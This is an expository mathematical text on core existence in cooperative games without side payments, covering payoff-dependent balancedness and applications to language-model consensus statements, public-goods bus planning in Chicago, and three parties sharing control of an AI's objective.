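In the illustrative game the successful weights are proportional to 2 and 1, the coefficients in the pair's limit $2x_1 + x_2 \le 4$. Billera proved that this always works in hyperplane games, in which every coalition S has a limit of the form

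$$\sum_{i \in S} b_{S,i}\, x_i \le v(S).$$

The coefficients must be nonnegative, not all 0, and positive for everyone in the grand coalition. In TU games they all equal 1. Billera interprets $b_{S,i} - 1$ as a tax rate, which might reflect how far player i has to travel to work with the others in S. A hyperplane game has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced with its own coefficients as weights, so there is no need to search for π. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem is the special case for TU games.

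He also extended the result to games in which only the grand coalition has a limit of this form, again with positive coefficients, and the other payoff sets need only be convex. The illustrative game is one of these. If such a game has a core outcome $x^*$, we can find suitable weights as follows. No coalition S can block $x^*$, so $x^*$ is not strictly inside V(S). Because V(S) is convex, we can draw a flat boundary with V(S) on one side and $x^*$ on the other side or on the boundary. Let $b_S$ be the coefficients of that boundary, and write $b_S \cdot x$ for the weighted total $\sum_{i\in S} b_{S,i}x_i$. Every vector in V(S) then has a weighted total of at most $b_S \cdot x^*$.

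Now suppose x is feasible for every coalition in a collection that is balanced under these weights. Then

$$b_N \cdot x = \sum_S \mu_S\, b_S \cdot x \le \sum_S \mu_S\, b_S \cdot x^* = b_N \cdot x^* \le v(N),$$

so the grand coalition can achieve x. The final step works only because V(N) is defined by a single weighted total. If V(N) has another shape, x can have a small enough total and still be out of reach.

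### Billera's counterexample

Billera's dissertation also contains a three-player game that has a nonempty core but is not balanced. Players 1 and 2 can divide 2 units between them in any way, so V({1,2}) is the set of payoffs with $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$. All three together can give at most 1 to player 1, 1 to player 2 and 0 to player 3. Every other coalition can give each of its members at most 0.

The only core outcome is (1, 1, 0). Players 1 and 2 need a total of at least 2 to prevent them from blocking, the grand coalition can give them no more than 1 each, and player 3 will not accept less than 0. Yet the game is not π-balanced for any π. Predtetchinski and Herings (2004), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*, go through the possible weights for players 1 and 2 in their pair:

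| Weights in {1,2} | A π-balanced collection | A vector feasible for all of it, but not for N |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | {1,2}, {3} | (2, 0, 0) |
| Larger for player 1 | {1,2}, {2}, {3} | (2, 0, 0) |
| Larger for player 2 | {1,2}, {1}, {3} | (0, 2, 0) |

With equal weights, players 1 and 2 run out of time together, just as in Scarf's condition. If player 1 has the larger weight, player 2 has time left over and spends it alone. That limits player 2 to 0, but player 1 can still take the pair's whole 2 units. If player 2 has the larger weight, the roles are reversed. In his argument, Billera mentions only the collection {1,2}, {3}, which settles the case of equal weights.

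Giving the players different total amounts of time makes no difference, because we can rescale them to equal amounts as before. Predtetchinski and Herings also consider giving some player no time at all. That player then needs no coalition, so nothing limits her payoff, and the condition fails again.

In the earlier game, the line that marks the pair's limit leaves V(N) only on the side towards (0, 4, 0), and unequal weights can exclude that side. Here the pair's line touches V(N) at a corner, (1, 1, 0), and leaves it in both directions, towards (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so no weights can exclude both sides.

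The example also depends on the grand coalition being unable to let players 1 and 2 divide their 2 units as they would on their own. If it could, V(N) would contain (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the game would meet Scarf's original condition.

For games in which every payoff set is convex, Billera found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Convexity is a natural assumption if coalitions can use lotteries. As before, we choose one list of weights $b_S$ for each smaller coalition, but we now test every possible list of weights α for the grand coalition instead of just one. Let $h_S(b)$ be the largest weighted total that S can reach under weights b. The core is nonempty if and only if we can choose the lists $b_S$ so that all the totals $h_S(b_S)$ are finite and, for every α,

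$$\sum_S \mu_S\, h_S(b_S) \le h_N(\alpha) \quad \text{whenever } \mu_S \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_S \mu_S\, b_S = \alpha.$$

In the counterexample, we can take weights of 1 and 1 for the pair {1,2}, which makes its largest total 2. The largest total is 0 for the other small coalitions and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ for the grand coalition. The pair's $\mu$ can't exceed $\alpha_1$ or $\alpha_2$, so the left side is at most twice the smaller of the two, which is never more than their sum. The test therefore detects the core that fixed weights miss. But it compares largest totals, which leave out too much of the shape of payoff sets that are not convex.

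### Weights that depend on the proposed payoffs

Predtetchinski and Herings removed the restriction to convex sets by letting all the weights vary with the payoff vector. In Billera's game, (2, 0, 0) violates balance when player 1 has the larger weight in the pair, and (0, 2, 0) does when player 2 has it. So we can give the larger weight to whichever of them gets less, which at (2, 0, 0) is player 2. Player 1 then has time left over and must belong to another coalition, which can give her only 0, so (2, 0, 0) is no longer feasible for every coalition in the collection. The same argument rules out (0, 2, 0), with the two players' roles swapped.

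A rule Π assigns to each payoff vector x a set Π(x) of weight systems. A game is Π-balanced if, for every x and every collection of coalitions that is π-balanced for some π in Π(x), x is feasible for the grand coalition whenever it is feasible for every coalition in the collection. Billera's condition is the case in which Π(x) contains one weight system, the same for every x.

Each set Π(x) must be convex, and the rule must be closed, as in Kakutani's theorem, which means that Π(x) must include all limits of weights allowed at points approaching x. Suppose that in Billera's game the player with less has a weight of ⅔ in the pair and the other has ⅓. The weights then jump as $x_1$ passes $x_2$. When the two payoffs are equal, Π(x) must contain both systems of weights because the rule is closed, and everything between them because Π(x) is convex. Predtetchinski and Herings allow all possible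 weights for the pair at that point.

The game is Π-balanced under this rule because every vector that is feasible for a balanced collection not containing N is in V(N). In any such vector, player 3 gets at most 0. If the collection includes {1,2}, the payoffs of players 1 and 2 add up to at most 2, so if they are equal, neither exceeds 1. If they differ, the player with more must also belong to another coalition in the collection, so she gets at most 0 and the other gets less. If the collection doesn't include {1,2}, nobody gets more than 0.

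The general theorem is that a game has a nonempty core if and only if it is Π-balanced for some Π of this kind. It assumes that the set of payoff vectors in V(N) giving every player at least what she could get alone is nonempty and bounded.

To prove that Π-balancedness guarantees a core, Predtetchinski and Herings use a version of the KKMS theorem in which the coalitions' points can vary within their faces, depending on the position in the simplex. Kakutani's theorem still guarantees a solution because it allows rules that assign convex sets. The rest of the proof is essentially the same as for Scarf's theorem.

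### Constructing the weights from a core outcome

The proof of the other direction starts with a core outcome $x^*$ and constructs a rule Π that works. For any coalition S and any vector x, let $g_S(x)$ be the vector on the boundary of V(S) reached by raising or lowering the payoffs of all the members of S by the same amount. Neither $g_S(x)$ nor $g_S(x^*)$ can give every member strictly more than the other, or the lower one would be strictly inside V(S). So some weights give $g_S(x)$ at least as large a weighted total as $g_S(x^*)$, others give it at most as large a total, and some weights in between make the two totals equal. Π(x) consists of the systems of weights that make the totals equal for every coalition.

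Now suppose that x is feasible for every coalition in a collection that is balanced under one of these systems. For each of these coalitions,

$$\pi_S \cdot x \;\le\; \pi_S \cdot g_S(x) \;=\; \pi_S \cdot g_S(x^*) \;\le\; \pi_S \cdot x^*.$$

The first inequality holds because x is in V(S), so we can only have raised payoffs to reach the boundary. The last holds because S cannot block $x^*$, so we can only have lowered payoffs from there. Multiplying by $\mu_S$ and adding up gives $\pi_N \cdot x \le \pi_N \cdot x^*$. Since $x^*$ is on the boundary of V(N), it equals $g_N(x^*)$, and by the choice of weights $\pi_N \cdot x^* = \pi_N \cdot g_N(x)$. We therefore cannot have lowered the payoffs in x to reach the boundary of V(N), so x is in V(N).

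This is the earlier argument with the flat boundaries, except that the weights for the grand coalition now depend on x. With these weights, comparing totals is decisive whatever the shape of V(N).

In Billera's game, where $x^*$ is (1, 1, 0), take x = (2, 0, 0). Both vectors are already on the boundary for the pair {1,2}, and their weighted totals are equal only if the two players have equal weights. For the grand coalition, we have to lower everyone's payoff in x by 1 to reach the boundary at (1, −1, −1), which has the same weighted total as (1, 1, 0) only if all the weight is on player 1. So a collection is balanced at (2, 0, 0) only if the coalitions it uses put all their weight on player 1. Unlike the pair {1,2}, the coalitions {1} and {1,3} do this, but they can't give player 1 more than 0, so (2, 0, 0) is not feasible for them. The construction excludes the same vector as the simpler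 rule, but by changing the grand coalition's weights instead of the pair's.

### Other ways to close the gap

Keiding and Thorlund-Petersen (1987) had already characterized the games with a core, in an article with the same title as Aumann's *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. They keep the weights fixed but check fewer vectors. They rank some coalitions below others, with single players at the bottom, and skip a vector if it can be blocked by a coalition ranked below any of those in the collection. Billera's game still fails this condition, because no coalition can block (2, 0, 0) or (0, 2, 0). So they also enlarge the payoff sets of the smaller coalitions while leaving V(N) unchanged. A game has a core if and only if some enlarged game meets their condition, or is a limit of games that do.

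Predtetchinski and Herings show how this works in Billera's game by raising what players 1 and 2 can each get alone from 0 to 1. Player 2 can now block (2, 0, 0), and player 1 can block (0, 2, 0). Of the vectors feasible for collections that contain {1,2} but not N, this leaves only (1, 1, 0) to check, and it is in V(N). But players 1 and 2 each get exactly 1 in the core. Predtetchinski and Herings see their own condition as having an advantage because it applies to the original game, without enlarged games or limits of them.

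Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), working independently around the same time, also let weights vary with payoffs in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*. They interpret the weights as rates at which coalition members can transfer payoffs to one another. In a TU game the rate is always one for one. If a payoff set has a curved boundary, the rate changes along it, so it is natural for the weights to change too. They regard Billera's condition for convex games as a forerunner of this idea.

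Their condition is slightly weaker than Π-balancedness because it applies only to vectors that no coalition can block, though they need a somewhat stronger assumption about bounded payoffs. They also show that the core contains at least one outcome for which the coalitions able to achieve it are balanced at the rates that apply there. By choosing suitable rates, one can therefore prove that the core contains outcomes of a particular kind, such as those in the partnered core, where no player needs another who does not need her in return.

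Bonnisseau and Iehlé add another game that no fixed weights can balance. A player alone can get at most 1. In a pair, neither player can get more than 2, and at least one gets at most 1. All three together can reach any payoffs that total at most 3. The only core outcome is (1, 1, 1). The grand coalition can't reach (1, 2, 1) or (1, 1, 2), since each totals 4. If player 2 has at least as much weight as player 3 in their pair, (1, 2, 1) is feasible for a balanced collection drawn from {2,3}, {1} and {3}. If player 3 has more, (1, 1, 2) is feasible for {2,3}, {1} and {2}.

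Here V(N) is defined by a single total, but the pairs' payoff sets are not convex. In Billera's game, every payoff set is convex, but V(N) has a corner. The two games together show that Billera's theorem about flat boundaries needs both of its assumptions.

To balance their game, Bonnisseau and Iehlé require each coalition's weights to give its members a weighted average payoff of 1, as in the core. At (1, 2, 1), every coalition smaller than the grand coalition that can achieve the vector must therefore give player 2 a weight of 0. For the grand coalition, they first lower the vector to (⅔, 5/3, ⅔), which has a total of 3, so an average of 1 requires a weight of ⅓ on player 2. The smaller coalitions cannot balance the grand coalition's weights because they give player 2 no weight.

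### Whether the condition is easier to check than the core

These characterizations may not help us decide whether a particular game has a core. Predtetchinski and Herings build Π from a core outcome, and Bonnisseau and Iehlé use the core outcome (1, 1, 1) to find their weights, so both start from an outcome that already shows the core is not empty.

The objection is stronger for Π-balancedness than for Scarf's condition. Scarf's condition has a long but finite list of collections to check for each number of players. With Π-balancedness, the collections can change from one payoff vector to the next, and there are infinitely many rules to try. Seven players form only 127 coalitions, so it is usually easier to test a proposed outcome directly. The condition is also inconvenient for proving that a core is empty. In a TU game, a single balanced collection that violates the Bondareva–Shapley inequality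 proves this, but in an NTU game one would have to show that every rule Π fails.

Testing directly whether an outcome is in the core can also be hard. Martínez Mori and Toriello study games in which players pool resources to produce public goods, and they prove that this test is co-NP-complete for such games, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Finding a core outcome can be hard too, even when balance guarantees that one exists. Kintali and colleagues prove that finding a core point is PPAD-complete using games that are balanced by construction, because V(N) contains every vector that is feasible for a balanced collection.

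The case for Π-balancedness is that it holds for exactly the games that have a core. If no fixed weights balance such a game, weights that vary with the payoffs will, so researchers don't need to look for a further kind of condition. They can also try to prove that every game in some class has a core by deriving the weights from the structure of the games, without knowing a core outcome in any of them, much as Scarf derived balancedness from convex preferences in markets.

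Song, Liu and Cui (2026), in *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility*, apply payoff-dependent weights to markets. They consider traders who can commit just some of their goods to a breakaway coalition, and whose utilities can jump as their bundles change. An allocation is in the fuzzy core if no such partial coalition can do better, which is a stricter requirement than being in the ordinary core. The same traders can break away at different rates of participation, with different payoffs, so a single fixed weight for each trader would not describe the coalition. Song and colleagues therefore use the participation rates as weights that depend on the payoffs. With Bonnisseau and Iehlé's theorem, they prove that the fuzzy core is nonempty if preferences are convex and a local stability condition holds.

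## A text generator shared by lottery: influence in proportion to numbers

In some games, the rules for sharing control guarantee that the game is balanced, so nobody has to search for suitable weights. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) studies a game of this kind, in which people with different opinions on an issue want a language model to write one statement for all of them. The model's output is a lottery over texts, and a coalition that leaves takes a share of the probability equal to its share of the people.

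Blair and Larson also use language models to estimate how much each person would like a text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. They prompt a model with each person's written opinion and take her utility from a text to be the probability that the prompted model would write it. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens.

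In the published version, Blair and Larson (2026) give a small example with one supporter of solar power and one of nuclear power. Each person's model begins with "invest in clean energy" with probability 0.7. The models then add a phrase about a diverse portfolio with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, so the whole text is worth 0.56 to the solar supporter and 0.63 to the nuclear supporter. "Go nuclear" is worth 0.2 and 0.6 to them. Both people prefer the portfolio text to the other three texts, so they have nothing to bargain over. When no text is best for everybody, a lottery can divide the probability among several.

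### What a coalition can secure

Let $U_i(p)$ be person i's expected utility from a lottery p, and let n be the number of people. A lottery p is in the ex-ante core if there is no coalition S and lottery q such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(q)\ \ge\ U_i(p)\quad\text{for every } i \in S,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. "Ex ante" means that people judge the lottery before the draw.

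The factor |S|/n is there because S chooses the text in only that fraction of cases, and the remaining cases are counted as worth 0 to its members. They might like some of what the others choose, but the definition counts only the value they can guarantee themselves when the others may pick a text that no member of S values. This corresponds to Aumann's α-effectiveness.

Suppose each of three people has a favourite text that is worth 1 to her and 0 to the others. A fourth text, the compromise, is worth 0.6 to everyone. One person controls a third of the probability and can secure ⅓ by assigning it to her favourite. Two people control two thirds and can secure ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.4 each by choosing the compromise. All three can secure 0.6 each. The table gives the largest factor by which each size of coalition could multiply the payoffs of all its members.

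| Lottery | Payoff to each person | One person | Two people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for the three favourites | 0.33 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equal chances for all four texts | 0.4 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The compromise for certain | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1 |

Any pair can block a lottery that gives each person's favourite a third of the probability. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, make the same point about public spending. In their example, two halves of a town each have a favourite project worth 3/5 to them, and both value a third project at 2/5. Splitting the budget evenly between the favourites gives everyone 3/10, so everyone would prefer to spend it all on the third project.

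The compromise is in the core. A pair acting alone can get a total payoff of at most ⅔ × 1.2 = 0.8, so at least one of the two would get 0.4 or less. All three together can get a total of at most 1.8, which the compromise already gives them.

The core also contains a lottery with a ⅔ chance of the compromise and a ⅓ chance of person 1's favourite, which gives payoffs of about 0.73, 0.4 and 0.4. Persons 2 and 3 get exactly what they could secure as a pair, and person 1 gets more than any pair could give her. No lottery is better for one of the three without being worse for another. So the ex-ante core protects people only up to the level their numbers can secure, and it allows considerable inequality above that.

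These comparisons depend on which outcomes are assigned a value of 0. If we add 1 to the value of every text for every person, nobody's ranking of lotteries changes. But the equal lottery over favourites is now worth 1.33 to each person, and a pair can secure only ⅔ × 1.6 = 1.07, so pairs no longer object to it. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't affect the comparisons, because it scales both sides of her inequality by the same factor. The zero point, however, has to represent a definite outcome, such as a text that does nothing for her.

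### Averaging the coalitions' lotteries

To apply Scarf's theorem, we define V(S) as the set of all payoff vectors x for which some lottery q gives $x_i \le \frac{|S|}{n}U_i(q)$ for each member i of S. A limit on length makes the number of possible texts finite, so these sets meet the theorem's technical conditions.

Take a balanced collection with weights $\lambda_S$ and a vector x that is feasible for every coalition in it. Let $p^S$ be a lottery with which S achieves x for its members. We combine these lotteries into one:

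$$p=\sum_S \lambda_S\,\frac{|S|}{n}\,p^S.$$

The coefficients are the ones that placed the centre of the simplex among the coalitions' centres in Shapley's proof, and they sum to 1 for the same reason. So p is a genuine lottery, and the grand coalition can choose it. Person i's payoff from it is

$$\begin{aligned}
U_i(p)&=\sum_{S}\lambda_S\,\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p^S)\\
&\ge\sum_{S\ni i}\lambda_S\,\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p^S)\\
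&\ge\sum_{S\ni i}\lambda_S\,x_i=x_i.
\end{aligned}$$

Hence x is in V(N), and the game is balanced.

The second line drops the coalitions that person i does not belong to. This is the step that needs nonnegative utilities. In a market, a trader's average included only the bundles from her own coalitions. Here everybody gets the same text, so person i also gets whatever the other coalitions chose, and the argument works only if those choices cannot give her negative utility.

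In the illustration, suppose persons 1 and 2 put their two thirds of the probability on the compromise and person 3 puts her third on her favourite. As separate coalitions they can be sure of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.33. Combining their choices gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.73, because person 3 also enjoys the compromise. If the pair had instead picked a text worth −1 to her, the combined lottery would give her ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓, well below what she could secure alone.

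Scarf's theorem now guarantees a lottery that no coalition can improve on for all its members. Blair and Larson require more, because they let a coalition block if one member gains and none loses. This permissive test, described at the beginning, can shrink the core. Suppose there are two people and two texts. The first text is worth 1 to both, and the second is worth 1 to person 1 and 0.5 to person 2. Choosing the second text for certain passes Scarf's test, since person 1 can never get more than 1 and person 2 can secure only 0.5 alone. It fails Blair and Larson's test, because switching to the first text helps person 2 without hurting person 1. Balancedness alone therefore doesn't prove that any lottery passes their test.

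### Maximising the product of utilities

Blair and Larson get the stronger result by choosing the lottery p* that maximises the product of everyone's expected utilities, known as Nash welfare. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, give a short proof that such a lottery is in the ex-ante core. Each person values at least one text, so the maximum product is positive and everyone's utility is positive too. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. If we move a small amount of probability from p* to another lottery q, that sum changes at the rate

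$$\sum_{i}\frac{U_i(q)-U_i(p^*)}{U_i(p^*)}=\sum_i\frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(p^*)}-n.$$

At a maximum this rate can't be positive, so the ratios $U_i(q)/U_i(p^*)$ sum to at most n for every q. Suppose a coalition S could block p* with q. Each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be larger, so the members' ratios would sum to more than n. The other people's ratios are not negative, so the full sum would also exceed n, which is a contradiction. Therefore no coalition can block p*. Like the averaging argument, this proof uses nonnegative utilities when it leaves out the people who are not in S.

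The lottery is also a market equilibrium of a kind that Duncan Foley studied in 1970, building on the work of the economist Erik Lindahl. Each person has a budget of 1/n and faces her own prices for the probability of each text. In the illustration, the compromise costs each person ⅓, and her own favourite costs her 5/9. With her budget of ⅓, she can buy either the compromise for certain or a 3/5 chance of her favourite, each worth 0.6 to her. The three people's prices for the compromise add up to 1, which is enough to pay for it. Their prices for any one favourite add up to only 5/9, so no favourite gets any probability. Foley proved that these equilibria are in the core for much more general utilities. Cookson and colleagues point out that this holds only under the test in which every member of a blocking coalition must gain.

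Finding p* is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve efficiently once they have a list of the texts. Blair and Larson then turn the lottery into instructions for writing one token at a time. The generator picks each next token in proportion to the total probability that p* gives to the texts continuing that way. If p* gives ½ to "A B", ¼ to "A C" and ¼ to "D", the generator starts with A three quarters of the time and follows it with B two thirds of those times, so it writes "A B" half the time, matching p*.

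The list of texts is hard to handle because it grows exponentially with the length of the texts. Blair and Larson shorten it by letting the generator choose whole blocks of tokens. The core guarantee then covers only the texts that remain on the list. Blair and Larson prove that the loss from shortening the list can be arbitrarily large, since the shortened list may leave out the one text that everybody likes.

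### The blocking test

Blair and Larson also ran a small simulation with three possible tokens at each of four steps, giving 81 possible texts. They gave each token and each simulated person a random vector, and made a person more likely to choose tokens whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to her own. A polarisation parameter set how strongly these preferences affected her choices. For each lottery, they used a linear program to find the largest factor by which any coalition could multiply the utilities of all its members using its share of the probability. The factor is never below 1, because the grand coalition can always keep the existing lottery.

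They compared three ways of writing. With the Nash-welfare lottery, the factor stayed at 1 at every level of polarisation. A uniform lottery over all the texts became steadily easier to block as polarisation rose. The utilitarian method, which always writes the single text with the largest total utility, became very easy to block. With no polarisation, the three methods do equally well because everybody values every text at 1/81.

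The utilitarian method fails because a large total can leave some people with almost nothing. If the compromise in the illustration were worth only 0.3 to each person, its total would be 0.9, less than the total of 1 for any one favourite, so the utilitarian method would always produce somebody's favourite. The other two people would get 0, although either could secure ⅓ alone.

For the Nash-welfare lottery, the simulation mostly confirms what the proof implies. Its test is slightly weaker than the definition, because a factor above 1 requires every member of the coalition to gain. The simulation is more informative about the two alternatives, which are both ordinary ways to combine opinions.

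The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated utilities are. Blair and Larson checked a related score against the ratings that 42 people gave to five statements about abortion. The score predicted the ratings better when the model was given more of a person's written opinion, but they describe the correlation as somewhat low even when it was given all of it. They suggest treating the generated statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

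People could also misstate their opinions. Fain and colleagues observe that core outcomes are easy to manipulate, because a person can deny liking something that others will pay for anyway. In the illustration, suppose person 1 pretends that the compromise is worth nothing to her. Maximising the product then gives the compromise a probability of ⅔ and her favourite ⅓. Her true payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.73, while the other two fall to 0.4. This is the unequal lottery from before, which is still in the core for everyone's true utilities, so checking for blocking coalitions would not reveal the lie. For large groups, Fain and colleagues design a randomised method that leaves people little to gain from lying, but it reaches the core only approximately.

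### Goods made from pooled resources

Martínez Mori and Toriello prove a general theorem about goods that everybody uses jointly. Each player i brings a list of resources $b^i$. A coalition S can produce any nonnegative amounts x of the goods that its pooled resources allow:

$$Ax\le\sum_{i\in S}b^i,$$

where the matrix A records how much of each resource a unit of each good requires. Player i's payoff is $v^i\cdot x$, the total value of the goods to her. The theorem states that the game is balanced, and so has a nonempty core, if nothing that any coalition could produce has a negative total value for any player.

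The proof repeats the averaging argument. If coalition S would produce $x^S$, the grand coalition produces $\sum_S\lambda_S x^S$. As in Scarf's market, this needs no more than everybody's total resources. Each player gets at least her average payoff from her own coalitions, plus whatever the other coalitions produce. The text lottery is the special case in which the only resource is probability and each person brings 1/n of it. The factor |S|/n from the earlier average is now part of $x^S$, since a smaller coalition produces less.

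The condition holds if no player puts a negative value on any good. It can also hold if a player dislikes one good but it is always produced together with enough of another good that the player likes. If every unit of runway must come with at least one unit of parkland, a player who values a unit of runway at −1 and a unit of parkland at 1 never gets a total value below 0. Without some assumption of this kind, the core can be empty.

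Scarf's theorem also applies to some payoffs that aren't linear, for example when a player's utility never falls as she gets more of a good, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Leaving out what other coalitions produce can't raise her utility, and the rest is a weighted average of what her own coalitions would produce. With diminishing returns, her utility from this average is at least the weighted average of her utilities from each coalition's output, so the game is still balanced. Fain and colleagues note that maximising the product can miss the core for some utilities with diminishing returns, and they have to maximise a different function to find a core outcome. Scarf's theorem was the weaker tool for text lotteries, but here it proves that a core outcome exists even where maximising the product may fail to find one.

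The averaging argument also requires the coalitions' weighted shares of the lottery to sum to 1. Individual shares need not be equal. If one laboratory holds half the votes and two others hold a quarter each, and a coalition commands the sum of its members' votes, the weighted shares still sum to 1. But if any two of three people could choose the whole lottery, the three pairs, each with weight ½, would together need one and a half times the available probability.

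Influence must also be divisible. In a committee election, a coalition with a third of the voters can claim a third of the seats, but seats can't be split. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, study elections in which each voter approves some of the candidates and wants as many of them as possible on the committee. When they wrote, it was still a major open problem whether every such election has a committee in the core. Using computations, they found one in every case with up to seven candidates, whatever the number of voters. At about the same time, Dominik Peters extended this to 15 candidates, or to any number of candidates if the committee has at most eight seats. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) offers a partial substitute for the product method. It gives a condition that a computer can check quickly and that guarantees a committee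 is in the core, though the search for a committee that meets it may fail. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) notes that when voters have more general preferences over indivisible outcomes, neither the core nor Lindahl's equilibrium is guaranteed to exist.

Berker and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Vincent Conitzer and others that blocking coalitions can help people decide when to build several AI systems for different groups instead of one for everybody.

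### Buses in Chicago

Martínez Mori and Toriello applied their theorem to Chicago's buses. Their motivating example has three riders who each pay a dollar. Two live and work downtown, and the third travels between distant suburbs. One long line could serve all three, but the two downtown riders could use their two dollars to run a short line much more often. If the agency spends too much on the long line, those two may leave.

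In the full study, the players are Chicago's 77 community areas, and the goods are the frequencies of 499 bus lines. The researchers estimated demand from 70,524 ride-hailing trips on 1 July 2024. Each trip adds a dollar to the budget of the area where it starts and another to the budget of the area where it ends. A rider values a line fully if it stops within 400 metres of both ends of her trip and not at all if either end is more than 1,600 metres away. A line's value to an area is the average of its values to the area's riders. No line has a negative value for any area, so the theorem guarantees a core plan.

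They tried two goals for the agency. The coverage goal maximises the payoff of the worst-served area, and the ridership goal maximises the average payoff, weighted by the areas' budgets. When they ignored possible breakaways, the coverage goal produced a wide grid of suburban lines, and the ridership goal put the entire budget into one downtown line. This extreme result comes from assuming that extra buses on a line never lose value. An algorithm then looked for blocking coalitions and changed the plan to satisfy at least some of their members. One such coalition under the coverage goal was six neighbouring areas along the North Shore, and one under the ridership goal was twelve areas in the South Side and Far South Side.

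These changes affected the best-served quarter of riders most. Under the coverage goal, they gained a lot because busy areas could credibly threaten to leave and the agency had to run more buses for them. The worst-served area ended up with less than before. Under the ridership goal, the best-served riders lost a lot as money moved to areas that the single downtown line had not served, and the average payoff fell. So the need to keep everyone from leaving can hurt or help poorly served riders, depending on the agency's goal.

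The data also influence who has bargaining power. Ride-hailing trips are much more common in the north of the city, and their users tend to be young and wealthy, so northern areas have larger budgets. In the lottery over texts, however, every person has the same share.

The algorithm did not reach the core for either goal. After 100 rounds it was still finding coalitions that could multiply every member's payoff by about 1.5 under the coverage goal and about 2 under the ridership goal, even though the theorem guarantees that a plan without such coalitions exists.

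## Three parties who rank an AI's objectives in a cycle: how much two of them may control

If influence is shared proportionally, two of three parties together hold two thirds of it. Many institutions let any two of three members decide everything, and some require all three to agree. The following example varies how much influence two parties hold together, from none to all, and shows where the core becomes empty.

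Three parties share an AI and must choose its objective. The candidates are a, b and c:

| Objective | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All three parties together can choose any lottery over the objectives, for example by having the AI spend part of its time on each. A pair acting without the third party gets s times what it would get if it fully controlled the AI, where s is between 0 and 1. A party acting alone gets 0.

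### Majority control

If s = 1, any two parties can direct the whole AI. Suppose it pursues a. Parties 2 and 3 both prefer c to a, so they switch it to c. Parties 1 and 2 both prefer b to c, so they switch it to b. Parties 1 and 3 both prefer a to b, so they switch it back to a. Each switch raises the payoff of each party making it by 1.

The equal lottery over a, b and c gives everyone 1, as rotation did in the pairing game, but here a pair can block it by mixing objectives. Parties 1 and 2 can move c's ⅓ probability to b, so that the AI pursues a with probability ⅓ and b with probability ⅔. This gives each of them 4/3 and leaves party 3 with ⅓.

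No other lottery does better, because for any objective with positive probability, two parties both prefer another one and gain by moving that probability to it. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, used this kind of substitution to show that if every alternative can lose a majority vote, so can every lottery over them. In the illustration, each pair can secure 4/3 for both its members, so (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) is in the fractional core. These payoffs total 4, but the payoffs from any lottery total 3, much as the pairs in the divide-one-unit game demanded more than the one unit available.

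Nakamura's theorem implies that a finite list of fixed objectives has a stable choice for all possible preferences exactly when some party has a veto or the list is shorter than the smallest number of winning coalitions with no common member. That number is three here, so a stable choice is guaranteed only if the list has at most two objectives. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) extended the theorem beyond voting rules.

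### The threshold of three quarters

For a general s, consider parties 1 and 2. Their best options are mixtures of a and b. Objective a gives them 2 and 0, b gives them 1 and 2, and twice party 1's payoff plus party 2's is 4 in both cases. Acting alone, the pair gets s times as much. The same calculation for the other pairs gives

$$2u_1+u_2\le 4s,\qquad 2u_2+u_3\le 4s,\qquad 2u_3+u_1\le 4s.$$

No pair can give a member more than 2s. If a payoff vector is feasible for all three pairs, adding the three pairs' limits shows that its total is at most 4s, which is no more than 3 if s ≤ ¾.

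A vector is feasible for the grand coalition exactly when its total is at most 3, nobody gets more than 2, and the three inequalities above hold with s = 1. Any vector feasible for all three pairs also meets the last two conditions. The remaining balanced collections are easy to check. If a pair and a single party act separately, the grand coalition can choose whatever the pair would have chosen, which gives the pair at least as much as before and the third party at least 0. The game is therefore balanced if s ≤ ¾. The equal lottery is then in the core, since each of the three sums is 3 at (1, 1, 1).

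Suppose that s is above ¾ and that some outcome is in the core. If everyone gets less than 2s, a pair does not block only if its inequality holds in reverse or with equality. Adding the three reversed inequalities gives a total of at least 4s, which is more than 3.

The other possibility is that one party, say party 1, gets at least 2s. Neither pair containing party 1 can then block. To keep parties 2 and 3 from leaving together, the outcome must give them at least 2s between them. This is immediate if either gets 2s alone. Otherwise, the condition 2u₂ + u₃ ≥ 4s must hold, and because u₂ is less than 2s, their sum is greater than 2s. The total for all three parties is again at least 4s. By symmetry, the same is true if party 2 or party 3 is the one who gets at least 2s, so the core is empty whenever s > ¾. At exactly ¾, the equal lottery is the only outcome in the core.

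Proportional control, with s = ⅔, passes. A pair that treats its members equally can then give them at most 8/9 each. But the core also contains the lottery that gives parties 1 and 2 payoffs of 4/3 each and party 3 only ⅓, because no pair could give party 1 or party 2 more than 4/3. Under the full proportional rule of Blair and Larson, party 3 could reject this lottery, because directing its own third of the AI would give it ⅔. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) applies the same rule to systems that choose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. It also defines a version in which coalitions try to improve their members' representation in the decision instead of their rewards.

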